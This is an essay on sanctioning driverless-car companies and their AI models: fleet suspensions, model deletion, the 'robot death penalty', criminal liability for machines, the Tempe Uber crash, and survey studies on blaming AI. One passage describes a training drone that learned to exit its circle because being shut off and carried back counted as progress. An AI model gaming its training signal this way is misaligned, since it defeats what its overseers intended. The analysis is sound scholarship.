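The aviation rule for a failed function would suit some driverless cars. A car that loses one function could finish its trip if it can still drive safely, then stay at the depot until a mechanic repairs the fault. A car might meet that condition after losing one of several cameras, but not after losing its brakes. The rule is harder to apply to a learned driving model, because engineers can't always separate one function from the rest the way Boeing could with MCAS.

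Airliners also carry two trained pilots, a human fallback that robotaxis lack. Even so, the 737 MAX crews struggled when the automatic function counteracted their inputs, and a robotaxi's remote staff are in a weaker position than those crews were.

Vehicle operators face a risk similar to Knight's when they roll back a driving model. The model works with maps, sensor software and messages from remote assistants, all of which may change between versions. If a company restores last month's model but keeps this month's map format, the old model might misread a closed lane as an open one. Operators should test a rollback with the current versions of everything else before they need it.

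The approach behind trading limits applies only partly to cars. A program can instantly check an order against a dollar limit, and if it rejects the order, the firm's position doesn't change. The equivalent in a car is the monitor in a Simplex design. Its check is harder to perform, and the car is still moving after a command is rejected.

Deletion is a poor emergency measure for vehicles. If a court found that a company had trained its driving model on unlawfully obtained recordings, an order to destroy the model would stop the whole fleet, even if its vehicles drove safely. The court could allow time for a staged halt. It could also allow time to train a lawful replacement, but the company would keep earning fares from the unlawful model in the meantime.

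## Arguments about punishing the machine or its operator

The FTC ordered Everalbum to destroy its models as a penalty for the way the company had used people's photos. Some legal scholars have asked whether a court could punish the machine itself. They usually write about "robots", by which they mean the software as well as any physical body it controls.

Punishment has a narrower meaning in law than in conversation. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) adopt the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition, in which a legal authority deliberately imposes something unpleasant on an offender because of an offence, and they take this to require a conviction. The suspension of Cruise's permits was not punishment in their sense, because no court had convicted the company. But a regulator who keeps a fleet off the road because of a past wrong needs much the same justification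 as a judge who passes a sentence.

### What punishment could achieve

Incapacitation is the simplest reason to punish. Disabling a decision model prevents it from causing another crash, just as prison prevents a burglar from breaking into houses. But a safety measure can prevent the same harm without a finding of guilt, and this reason no longer applies once engineers have repaired the fault. Disabling the model also leaves the company free to write another one just as carelessly. If the danger comes from how a company tests its software or reports its crashes, the authority has to act against the company's permit.

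Deterrence works only on someone who can learn of a threat and respond to it. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) points out that a legal penalty influences a robot only if its algorithm counts the penalty as a cost. A driving model switched off for six months will drive exactly as it did before, unless engineers have changed it in the meantime.

Switching a machine off can make its behaviour worse. Lemley and Casey describe a drone that engineers were training to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, the engineers turned it off and carried it back inside. The drone then started turning away from the centre when near the edge, because in its training data leaving the circle was a quick way to end up closer to the centre.

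Engineers could write legal penalties into the algorithm, but they would have to set the right amounts. Lemley and Casey warn that a robot whose algorithm already assigns the right cost to harm will make worse decisions if its designers add punitive damages, the extra sums that American courts sometimes award to punish a defendant. If engineers multiplied the cost of hitting a cyclist by 20 and left the cost of other collisions alone, the car might brake hard for every shadow shaped like a bicycle, and the drivers behind would run into it.

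Threats make more sense against a company, whose managers can read the law and change the software. According to the economic theory that Lemley and Casey discuss, associated with Gary Becker, the authority should set the penalty so that

probability of detection × penalty = harm caused.

If regulators catch one in five companies that conceal a fault, and each concealment does $2 million of harm, the penalty should be $10 million. This penalty is hard to set in practice because nobody knows how many concealed faults go undetected, especially with a new technology.

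Retribution means giving offenders what they deserve, even if this prevents no future crime. The punishment also must not exceed what they deserve. In Abbott and Sarch's example, executing a jaywalker would be wrong even if it saved lives by frightening other pedestrians into using crossings. It is hard to see how a driving model could deserve punishment, because on the usual view it feels nothing and has no guilty mind. A company feels nothing either, but it acts through people who can know that they are breaking a rule.

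A conviction also expresses condemnation, because making conduct a crime declares it a public wrong, as Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* explains. The public can understand that declaration even if the offender, such as a machine, can't. But if a court condemned a driving model for a crash, the public could easily conclude that no person had done anything wrong. By contrast, California's finding that Cruise had misrepresented safety information made it clear that the company was at fault.

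Victims may also get some satisfaction from seeing the wrongdoer punished. This reason applies most directly to the machine, because an injured person may be angry with the car that hit them and care little about who wrote its software.

### The robot death penalty

Lemley and Casey write about remedies, which are what a court gives the winner of a civil case. One remedy is an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Judges find injunctions hard to write for robots because an order must be specific. A judge can't just tell a company to obey the law or to stop its cars hitting children. Lemley and Casey imagine an order to stop the car if there is more than a 0.2 per cent chance that a pedestrian is about to enter the junction. The company then has to turn the order into code. Lemley and Casey want courts to allow time for testing because rushed code is often bad.

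Sometimes a court can't write an order that would prevent the harm a robot causes, because nobody understands why the robot causes it or because the harm is inseparable from the way the robot was programmed. The court could then have the robot shut down, which Lemley and Casey call the "robot death penalty" and describe as a simple and effective but blunt way to enforce an injunction. Courts already order the killing of dogs that repeatedly attack people and the shutdown of dangerous machines, so they could probably order a robot shut down over its owner's objections.

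Lemley and Casey argue that a shutdown must cover every robot running the same code. In their view, disabling only the robot that did the damage would make sense only as revenge. If a fleet pools what its cars learn, every car would have to stop unless engineers could find and isolate the faulty input. The exception is a manufacturing defect in one robot or batch. A badly fitted brake sensor in a single taxi, for example, is no reason to disable the others.

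They use "shutting down a robot" to mean destroying all of its underlying code. They also suggest that withdrawing it would let engineers find out what went wrong by running tests that would be too disruptive while it was in service. These aims conflict because engineers can't test a model once every copy is destroyed. A court could avoid the conflict by letting investigators keep a sealed copy until they finish.

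A surviving copy also makes the penalty reversible. Lemley and Casey note that a company could alter the code and return the robot to service, much as software firms now patch their products. They think it becomes harder to do this with confidence as a robot learns on its own and its designers understand it less. For such a robot, they prefer restoring a version that worked and changing it to keep the same fault from developing again. Knight Capital's experience is a reason to test the older version first.

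Destruction also removes whatever the robot did well. A system that has learned from its own experience may have unusual strengths that are tied to its faults. Lemley and Casey would accept destruction only with strong evidence that the robot did more harm than good, and only if no less intrusive remedy would solve the problem. They expect this to be rare, partly because market forces and ordinary remedies will often deal with a bad product first. They also worry that each shutdown ends a line of innovation. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes would not justify destruction under their test, because a freeway ban removes most of the danger and leaves the rest of the service running.

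Elsewhere in the article they suggest a harsher rule, shutting down the worst 10 per cent of robots in each category every year. This would push companies to keep improving, but it compares each system only with its rivals. If ten driving systems were all safer than human drivers, the rule would still remove one, and some of its passengers would go back to human drivers.

Lemley and Casey's strongest objection is that disabling a machine can harm owners who aren't parties to the case. Courts generally can't take such people's property without due process, which includes notice and a chance to be heard. The rule is less clear for software. In 2006 a Texas court ordered the satellite television company EchoStar to disable infringing functions in video recorders that customers already had. Lemley and Casey accept that a court can order a company to send out changes, especially if owners may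 refuse them. A company can probably also stop supporting a product remotely. But they think an "upgrade" whose real purpose is to make somebody's product useless goes too far.

Disabling a car can penalise an owner who has done nothing wrong. This objection applies to private cars but not to a robotaxi company that owns its fleet, because the company can defend itself in court. An order that switched off automated driving but left the steering wheel working would take less from a private owner than one that immobilised the car, although the owner may have paid a good deal for the function.

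### Revenge for the victim

Christina Mulligan, a law professor, would sometimes give the robot to its victim. *Revenge against Robots* (Mulligan, 2018) starts with an imaginary society in which a generous charity quickly pays everyone hurt in a road accident, so nobody has to sue. Mulligan thinks an injured pedestrian would still feel frustrated, because the driver who hit them has simply walked away.

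She distinguishes retribution, which concerns what the wrongdoer deserves, from revenge, which also involves a personal desire in the victim. She says the purpose of revenge is satisfaction, which restores the victim's standing after somebody has treated them as if they did not matter. Hurting the wrongdoer is one way to restore that standing, but an apology or a court's public statement that the victim was in the right can also do it.

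Mulligan's main example is a gardening robot that learns from experience and one day begins breaking ground-floor windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of that model has done this, and its programmers can't explain it. She argues that the robot is the most sensible thing to identify as the cause of the damage, so being angry with it is no more confused than being angry with a dog that bites the postman.

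She does not think that the robot's lack of a guilty mind matters. Either the robot is as blameworthy as a person, or it is like a rock, which neither deserves nor fails to deserve any particular treatment. Either way, its moral status is no reason to spare it. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks that punishment would wrong the robot, but it does not address whether punishment would wrong the owner, who can be treated in ways they do not deserve.

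Mulligan accepts the criticism of American laws that let police seize property used in a crime from owners who knew nothing about it. She still thinks that owners could forfeit some robots, as they can lose a dangerous dog, and that the risk would encourage them to train their robots carefully and buy insurance. If the loss would be disproportionate, for instance because the robot is unique, she would accept something milder. Options include examining the code for a way to prevent further harm, or erasing some of the robot's memory so that it has to learn again. Owners could also pay the robot's value and keep it, as English owners once did when an object had killed somebody. But she expects victims to find most satisfaction in noxal surrender, an early medieval practice in which the owner handed over the animal or object that had done the harm. The victim could then use the robot or destroy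 it.

Mulligan cites mixed psychological evidence. One experiment found that revenge satisfied people when the wrongdoer understood the reason for it. Since a robot can't show this understanding in a way people would appreciate, Mulligan wants an authority or the public to formally recognise the act. Another study found that revenge can prolong people's anger by keeping their minds on the offence. Mulligan argues only that people should punish robots if doing so turns out to help the injured.

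Lemley and Casey accept that punishing a robot may benefit victims, but they call it socially wasteful. They compare it to kicking a puppy that can't understand why it is being hurt. The punishment doesn't teach the robot anything. They expect juries to want it anyway, so they suggest limiting the remedies that juries can order or leaving juries out of some of these decisions.

Mulligan's argument is weaker for driverless taxis than for her gardener example. She says that people may reasonably blame the developer when many similar devices make the same mistake. If a Waymo car injured a cyclist and the company handed it over, the cyclist could smash it, but the same software would still be driving thousands of other cars. A public finding against the company, followed by an apology from its chief executive, would cost society less than a wrecked car and might do more for the cyclist's standing.

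### Treating a machine as a criminal

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three ways to apply criminal law to harm done through AI. In the first, a person who uses the system as an instrument is the offender. In the second, a person may be liable for an offence they did not intend if it was a natural and probable consequence of how they made or used the system. In the third, direct liability, the system itself is the offender.

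Abbott and Sarch quote Hallevy's case for direct liability, in which he sees no reason to exempt a system that meets every requirement of an offence, given that courts already convict corporations. He is more hesitant in the preface to a later book. There he allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines yet, but he regards such liability, which he calls an "odd consequence", as inevitable unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law.

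Hallevy treats a period out of service as the machine's equivalent of a prison sentence. Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective* quotes him as saying that courts can adapt any human punishment to corporations and robots, although he doubts that imprisonment would do much good with robots. His chapter *Punishibility of Artificial Intelligence Technology* cites an American judge who in 1988 considered how to imprison a bottling company. When the judge asked a US marshal, the marshal said he could close the plant and guard it, or let employees in and limit sales. By the same reasoning, suspending a taxi fleet for a fixed term would imprison the company that runs it.

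Scholten, in *The Robo-Criminal* (2019), proposed robot equivalents for the other penalties too. Deleting the software would take the place of execution, and the robot's insurance would pay any fine. For community service, a self-driving car could take disabled children to school after engineers had reprogrammed it. In her view, a temporary shutdown would reduce risk and give designers, operators and owners a reason to prevent misconduct. But she thinks reprogramming serves the aims of criminal law best, so she would replace a fixed term in a "robo-jail" with a shutdown that lasts until somebody has fully reprogrammed the robot, which is close to an ordinary safety measure.

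Scholten accepts that these punishments work by hurting the people behind the robot. An owner whose car comes back without software has to buy new software, and sales of the model fall. She thinks this mostly affects the right people, since the designers lose money and can make the product safer. But the owner pays first and can't rewrite the code, while a fine would reach the designers directly.

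Abbott and Sarch examine the idea most carefully and reject it. They focus on what they call Hard AI Crime, in which a machine does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but nobody behind it can be identified as a criminal. For example, two programmers' contributions might interact in a way neither could reasonably have foreseen, causing the machine to deliberately run into people wearing striped shirts. In other cases, so many people worked on the software, or worked on it so long ago, that tracing the fault to individuals is impractical. There are also cases where several people were each slightly careless, but none was careless enough to deserve a conviction.

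They think a conviction could then have some value, because it might deter developers and owners and would express condemnation. They argue that lawyers could construct a coherent legal theory of a machine's guilt by analogy with companies, which courts can convict when the fault lies in procedures rather than in one employee. But punishment also has to be better than the alternatives, including doing nothing. Punishing AI would require radical changes to the law and could hurt innocent people. It might also lead to "rights creep", in which people who treat a machine as an offender start granting it rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability.

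None of these authors bases an objection on the interests of present machines. Mulligan assumes that no current or near-future robot is complex enough to have rights. Lemley and Casey think the law may one day recognise rights for robots, as it has for corporations, and that these could include a right not to be shut down without due process.

### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong target, and could not have predicted this choice. The commander who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the machine is pointless if it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible, and that using such weapons is therefore unethical.

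Lawmakers can close part of this gap for driverless cars by making a named company responsible for every journey, as Britain has done, so that victims know whom to sue. But a company can owe compensation without deserving blame, and blame is the subject of John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). Danaher argued that people look for somebody to punish when an agent causes serious harm, and that they will keep doing so as robots cause more of it, even though neither the robots nor their makers will usually be fit targets. He warned that the public might lose confidence in the law or punish a scapegoat. He also saw an opportunity for people who want the law to rely less on retribution.

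Sven Nyholm replied to arguments of this kind in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He thinks that a self-driving car acts in collaboration with people rather than alone, and that responsibility belongs mainly with those people because they set its goals, watch how it performs and can change or withdraw it. This fits a robotaxi fleet well, because the company updates the model and chooses where it drives, but less well when a fault first appears, before anybody could have known that the model needed changing.

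In *Debunking (the) Retribution Gap* (2020), Steven Kraaijeveld accepts that people will want to punish, but argues that this desire is not good evidence that anyone deserves punishment. He thinks people should learn to control it, as they should control a prejudice they know they have. If he is right, the retribution gap is a problem of managing anger, and convicting a robot to fill it would be a mistake.

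The gap is also narrower than it looks in the best-documented cases. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud when they met state officials. Knight Capital had no automatic limit that could stop its orders. In both cases the software did something nobody intended, but people also made decisions an authority could criticise. An investigator should look for such decisions before concluding that only the machine can be blamed.

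### Legal personality as a shield

To convict a machine, a court would probably have to treat it as a legal person, a status that lets an entity own property, make contracts and appear as a defendant. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed giving robots this status in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), while the European Parliament was considering a form of "electronic" personality for them. They accepted that lawmakers could grant it, but feared that people would use it to shield themselves from liability, and that a robot might violate someone's rights with no effective way to hold it to account.

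Suppose a taxi company makes every car a legal person with $50,000 to its name. One car then causes an injury that costs $2 million. The victim sues the car and wins, but collects only $50,000, while the company keeps the fares from the rest of the fleet. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring each car to carry $2 million of insurance, but that insurance would protect the victim equally well if the car were not a legal person.

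Companies may not need new legislation to give an algorithm legal personality. Lemley and Casey quote an argument that anybody can do so by putting the algorithm in control of a limited liability company. Courts sometimes hold the owners liable when a company exists only to avoid debts, but a victim would have to pay lawyers to pursue that claim.

### Sanctions on companies and managers

A fine is easier to adjust than a suspension, and it does not stop the service. It also moves money to the public, whereas idle cars benefit only competitors. But authorities often set fines too low. Cruise made three payments, totaling about $2.1 million, over what it told officials. By Becker's rule, if such conduct had a one-in-five chance of detection, that sum would be the right fine for only about $420,000 of harm.

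A per-vehicle fine increases with the size of the fleet, as does the danger from a shared fault. At the EU's maximum of €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, a recall the size of Waymo's in June 2026 could expose a manufacturer to about €116 million in fines. Fining a company that much for a fault it reported promptly would be a mistake, because it would give other companies a reason not to report theirs.

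Revoking a company's permit also stops it from operating its systems, which a fine can't do. Revocation is the better sanction when regulators can no longer believe the company's safety data.

Both sanctions fall on the company, so a manager who hid a crash might lose nothing. In some fields, American law addresses this by holding executives personally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse. He was liable because he had the authority to prevent the infestation and failed to do so, even though he had not caused it himself. He was fined only $250, but the criminal record probably mattered more to him.

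Applying such a strict rule to driving software would be harsh, because a chief executive can have a warehouse cleaned but can't ensure that a learned model has no faults. Personal liability is easier to defend for conduct that managers control, such as hiding evidence, ignoring a known fault or cutting a safety team below the size the company promised the regulator. Detecting such misconduct is also a problem. Lemley and Casey note that big conspiracies often fail because so many people know about them, and that a robotics firm may need fewer people for a cover-up. They cite a proposal to protect whistleblowers who report design flaws.

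### The safety driver in Tempe

The person nearest the machine is often the easiest to prosecute. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to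 watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the collision. A county prosecutor said in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

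In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, blame falls on a person who had only limited control over it, which shields the system's reputation and its makers from most of the damage. Elish found this pattern in accounts of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

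Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job and she was looking at a phone. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed. Prosecuting her alone did nothing to make the next safety driver's task easier. It would have been fairer to treat the company's choices as wrongs in their own right and to penalize the managers who made them if they knew the risk.

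A driverless taxi has no safety driver like Vasquez, so the blame for a crash could fall on a remote assistant. An assistant with 30 seconds to answer a request, and a dozen more waiting, might wrongly tell a car that it may cross a junction. Any prosecutor should first find out how many cars the company had assigned to each assistant and what the car's cameras showed.

### Who bears a fleet suspension

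Suspending a fleet harms its passengers as well as its operator. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet carries 100,000 passengers a week. The company makes $5 on each ride, and a passenger who has to travel another way loses $4 on average in higher fares and waiting time. A ten-week suspension would cost the company $5 million and its passengers $4 million. A $5 million fine would cost the company the same amount and its passengers nothing, unless the company raised fares to pay it. Many new services, however, lose money on every ride. A suspension might save such a company cash in the short run, and the penalty would be lost growth and angry investors.

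Losses vary widely around the average. A passenger with a car at home barely notices. A blind passenger with a guide dog may lose much more, because a driverless car has no driver to refuse the dog. In September 2025 the US Justice Department sued Uber, alleging that its drivers routinely refused people with service animals or folding wheelchairs. Someone who has to travel seated in a wheelchair may lose little, because an ordinary Jaguar has no ramp.

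Human taxi drivers gain fares while the fleet is idle. The people who clean, charge and repair the robotaxis lose shifts, though they had no say in what the company told the regulator. Less than two months after California suspended its permits, Cruise dismissed nine senior managers and then announced that it would cut about 900 jobs. Most of the workers in those jobs had done nothing wrong, though the managers may have been partly at fault.

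Private owners are worse off than passengers because they have already paid for their cars. If an authority suspends a driving system to punish its manufacturer, someone in another state who bought a car to drive itself on long motorway journeys may no longer be able to use it that way. The manufacturer should at least have to compensate these owners, which would also shift the cost to the company that broke the rule.

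Competitors usually benefit when a rival leaves the road, but they lose out if the authority restricts every company, as China reportedly did when it froze new permits after the Wuhan stoppage. Such a freeze may make sense as a safety measure, but as a sanction it would be indefensible because it penalises companies for a breach they did not commit.

Most punishments hurt bystanders to some extent. Courts send parents to prison even though their children suffer too. A safety suspension also burdens passengers, but it protects them from a dangerous car. Once the car is safe again, extending the suspension gives them no benefit, and it may lead to injuries if the system is safer than the human drivers who replace it.

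### Tests for a proportionate sanction

Abbott and Sarch require that a punishment do more good than harm, not exceed what the offender deserves, and have no better alternative. Their test needs more detail when the punishment is taking a working system out of service, because so much of the burden falls on other people.

In the earlier example, a company misreports a braking fault and the regulator suspends its permit. Engineers repair the brakes in two months. The regulator has checked the repair and is considering extending the suspension by four months as punishment.

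| Test | The four extra months |
|---|---|
| An authority has proved that somebody broke a rule, after hearing the accused | Pass, if the company had a hearing |
| The burden falls mainly on those who broke the rule or could have prevented the breach | Doubtful, because passengers and depot staff lose too |
| The sanction achieves something that the safety measure has not | Pass, if it deters other companies from hiding faults |
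| No milder sanction would work as well | Fail, unless fines and action against managers would not be enough |
| It covers only the software, functions and places connected with the breach | Doubtful, because the repaired cars are no longer faulty |
| The total burden, including the share borne by others, fits the seriousness of the wrong | Depends on how dangerous the fault was and how long the company hid it |
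| It ends on a set date or when the company meets a stated condition | Pass |

In most cases, the decision will depend on whether a milder sanction is available. A fine equal to four months of lost fares would deter the company about as well, and the managers who hid the fault could face charges while the cars stay in service. The extra months off the road are easier to defend if the company has already paid such fines and kept hiding faults. But the regulator would then also have good reason to doubt the company's evidence about the brakes, so keeping the cars off the road would again be a safety measure.

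Deleting the model would fail more of these tests than suspending it, since deletion destroys software that engineers have already repaired. Deletion can still be proportionate if the model is itself a product of the wrongdoing, as the FTC alleged about Everalbum's facial recognition, because the company then loses something it was never entitled to have.

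## Surveys and experiments on blaming and punishing machines

Mulligan's case for letting victims punish robots and Danaher's retribution gap both depend on the claim that ordinary people will want to punish a machine that hurts somebody. Psychologists can test this claim. Most of their experiments use short invented stories. Researchers change one detail, such as whether a pilot is a person or a program, and compare the answers of people who read different versions.

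### How much people want to punish a machine

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, recruited 3,315 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about a harmful act that an AI program, a robot or a person had committed in medicine or war, either under human supervision or completely autonomously.

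Participants who read about a machine also rated whether punishing it would achieve anything. They then rated whether they would let such machines own assets, which a machine would need in order to pay compensation. They also rated whether they would let them have some physical independence, without which criminal punishment is hard to imagine. In the table, the first three ratings run from 0 to 3 and the others from −2 to 2, so a negative number means participants disagreed on average.

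| Statement | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| It was responsible | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| It should be punished | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| It was aware of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |
| Punishment would achieve retribution | −0.89 | |
| Punishment would deter it | −0.75 | |
| Punishment would reform it | 0.55 | |
| Such machines should own assets | −0.96 | |
| Such machines should have physical independence | −0.55 | |

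Participants wanted some punishment for the machine, though they doubted it would work and opposed the conditions that would make it possible. Their desire to punish a person was about 0.9 standard deviations stronger. Whether the agent was supervised and whether the machine had a body made very little difference.

Participants disagreed a good deal about how much to punish the machine. Their ratings averaged 1.42 with a standard deviation of 1.28, which is larger than it would have been if they had chosen the four possible answers equally often. Many wanted no punishment at all, so others must have wanted quite a lot.

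In the study by Lima and colleagues, people who thought that a machine could be reformed were no keener to punish it (a correlation of −0.02), whereas those who expected deterrence or retribution were somewhat keener (0.34 and 0.28). This is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that reform may be the main motive, which they based on its being the only purpose participants expected punishment to serve. Participants may also have had a purpose that the researchers did not ask about, such as warning other developers.

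The researchers got similar results from a smaller sample of 244 people chosen to match the US population. But neither story was about a car, and attitudes to a military robot may not carry over to a taxi.

Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, presented 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's example of a weapon that attacks surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, but Kneer and Christen did not ask them whether they wanted to punish it. People can blame something without wanting to punish it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, give the example of a forest fire, which people may blame for driving them from their homes.

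### Blame shared between a driver and a car

Awad and colleagues ran five studies in the United States. In their stories, a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One drove and the other was supposed to correct mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and in most of the studies the researchers combined the two ratings.

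When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver heavily, whether it was a person or a machine. When both drivers failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants blamed the machine less than the person. The figures below come from the first study, which had 786 participants, and appear in full in the 2018 preprint *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*.

| Who drove and who monitored | Rating of the person | Rating of the machine |
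|---|---|---|
| Person drove, machine monitored | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drove, person monitored | 73 | 57 |
| Machines did both | | 68 and 69 |

The machines made the same mistakes in every case, but their ratings were 11 to 15 points lower when they shared the driving with a person. Awad and colleagues fear that juries would therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, and suggest that federal safety rules may be needed.

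The size of the effect weakens this argument. On average, the person's rating was 17 points above the machine's in the first study and 11 points above in the fourth, in which 375 people read realistic newspaper articles. When the polling company YouGov showed the same articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans, the gap was under 3 points. These results are a weak basis for predicting verdicts, especially as jurors hear weeks of evidence rather than reading one article.

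The result is still relevant to test cars with safety drivers, such as the one in Tempe. TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* describes a later experiment on partly automated cars, in which participants mainly blamed the driver for crashes even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid them.

A driverless taxi has no human driver to share the blame. The nearest case is the fully automated car in Awad and colleagues' second study. When it failed to avoid a pedestrian, participants gave the car or its manufacturer a rating of 76 and the person inside a rating of 33, even though that person had no part in the driving.

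### Whether blaming the machine protects the company

If a regulator deleted a driving model as punishment, people might accept a smaller fine for the company, or they might still want the full amount. Lima and colleagues left a similar question for later research, whether punishing the manufacturer would reduce people's wish to punish the machine. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) say in *Till I can get my satisfaction* that there is little research on the public's desire to punish AI. They list as an open question whether blame is zero-sum, so that blaming the machine more means blaming the people behind it less.

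No direct test of this was found. The nearest experiments measure how people divide blame or responsibility before anyone has been punished, and several suggest that people assign less of it to a person when a machine is involved. Kneer and Christen's participants partly excused the human commander when an autonomous weapon committed the war crime. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) reports that when a delegated task turned out badly, people judged the delegator more leniently if the task had gone to an artificial agent rather than a person.

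Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and war in which a person and a machine acted independently. In the third study, the more participants blamed the person, the less they blamed the machine, and vice versa.

*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) reports the largest shift, from an experiment in which 300 people read about a legal decision. As the AI's part in the decision grew, participants' average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, and their rating of the AI's rose from 2.0 to 4.8. But the stories also gave the human less authority as the AI did more, so participants may simply have been right to hold the human less responsible.

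Shifting blame to a machine may not help its manufacturer as much as it helps a person who works alongside it. In Lima and colleagues' study, participants wanted more punishment for both the machine and its manufacturer when the machine was completely autonomous than when it was supervised. They wanted less punishment only for the supervisor. If blame were strictly zero-sum, the manufacturer's share should have fallen as the machine's rose.

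*The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) is also mildly reassuring, because participants in its three experiments never blamed property, such as an artificial agent, more than its owner. However, they always judged the two together, and might have blamed the property more if they had judged it alone.

Companies might still try to shift blame through how they describe an accident. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students at the University of South Carolina a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose medical advice had killed someone. One version made the program the subject of the sentences, saying it "made an error". The other described it as a tool the company had created.

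Petersen and Almor report that students assigned the company less responsibility under the first wording, based on a statistical model that also accounted for the students' experience with AI. Without that model, the company's average was slightly higher under the first wording, at 72 out of 100, than under the second, at 69. A study of this size can reliably detect only a difference in averages of about 12 points, so it can't settle whether the wording matters. Under both wordings, students assigned the company far more responsibility than the program, whose average was about 49.

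The experiments suggest that people may excuse a supervisor but not a manufacturer, so the results don't predict how people would treat a robotaxi company that is both. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that a regulator had deleted the model and others that the regulator had done nothing, then asking both groups how much the company should pay.

It would be better still if participants had to give up something of their own to punish the company, because ticking a box marked "severe punishment" requires no sacrifice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), real people chose between keeping money and giving it to a carbon-offset scheme, after advice from an AI or a person. Evaluators could then spend some of their own points to reduce a selfish person's payment.

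### Accepting a fleet-wide shutdown

A brief search found no study that asked people whether they would accept the shutdown of a whole fleet after one crash. Several experiments tested whether one machine's failure lowers people's opinion of other machines, which would probably affect whether they would accept such a shutdown.

When an AI system fails, people's opinion of other AI systems falls by more than a person's failure lowers their opinion of other people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) found this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants, on government uses of AI such as allocating benefits and law enforcement. In the first study of *The AI Double Standard* (2024), 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant that behaved immorally. Participants thought worse of AIs or humans as a group in both cases, but the paper's two experiments together suggest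 that people judge AIs more harshly. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in four experiments and attributes it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors.

This belief is roughly correct for cars that share a decision model, and therefore its faults, until engineers change the software. People who think this way should find a fleet-wide shutdown easy to understand, but they may also want to stop a rival company's cars, which run different software. Many of these participants would probably have considered China's reported freeze on new permits for every robotaxi company sensible.

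People who think less of a service may still be unwilling to lose it. A passenger who takes a driverless taxi to work every day might distrust it after a crash but still object to a suspension. A useful survey would tell respondents the consequences of a suspension, for instance that passengers would lose 100,000 rides a week and that some would switch to human drivers who crash more often. It could also vary the severity of the order, from a freeway ban to a complete shutdown, to find out whether people would accept a milder restriction.

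### Trust after a service returns

None of these experiments followed people through a suspension and the return of the service, so they can't show how a suspension changes trust, but they do give conflicting hints. Dai and colleagues report that people believe AI can't learn from its errors, which may lead them to keep distrusting a repaired car. Lima and colleagues' participants, however, thought on balance that machines could be reformed. The two results may be compatible, because Dai and colleagues compared AI with people, whereas Lima and colleagues asked about machines alone. People could think that machines learn from their mistakes, but less well than people do.

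If so, a company would do better to show passengers what it had changed than to wait for them to forget. A fixed-term suspension imposed purely as punishment would not show them that anything had changed.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise was suspended more because officials felt the company had misled them than because of the crash itself.

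Researchers could use Waymo's suspensions in 2026 to study this outside the laboratory. The flood pause in May, for example, stopped the service in four cities but not in the others. After such a pause, they could survey passengers in both groups of cities. Bookings would be a less reliable measure because they also depend on fares, waiting times and the weather.

### Whether punishment would satisfy victims

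Lima and colleagues' results support part of Mulligan's argument, because many participants wanted the machine punished. But participants did not expect the punishment to achieve retribution. Nobody in the study saw a machine punished, so the researchers could not measure whether punishment would make anyone feel better.

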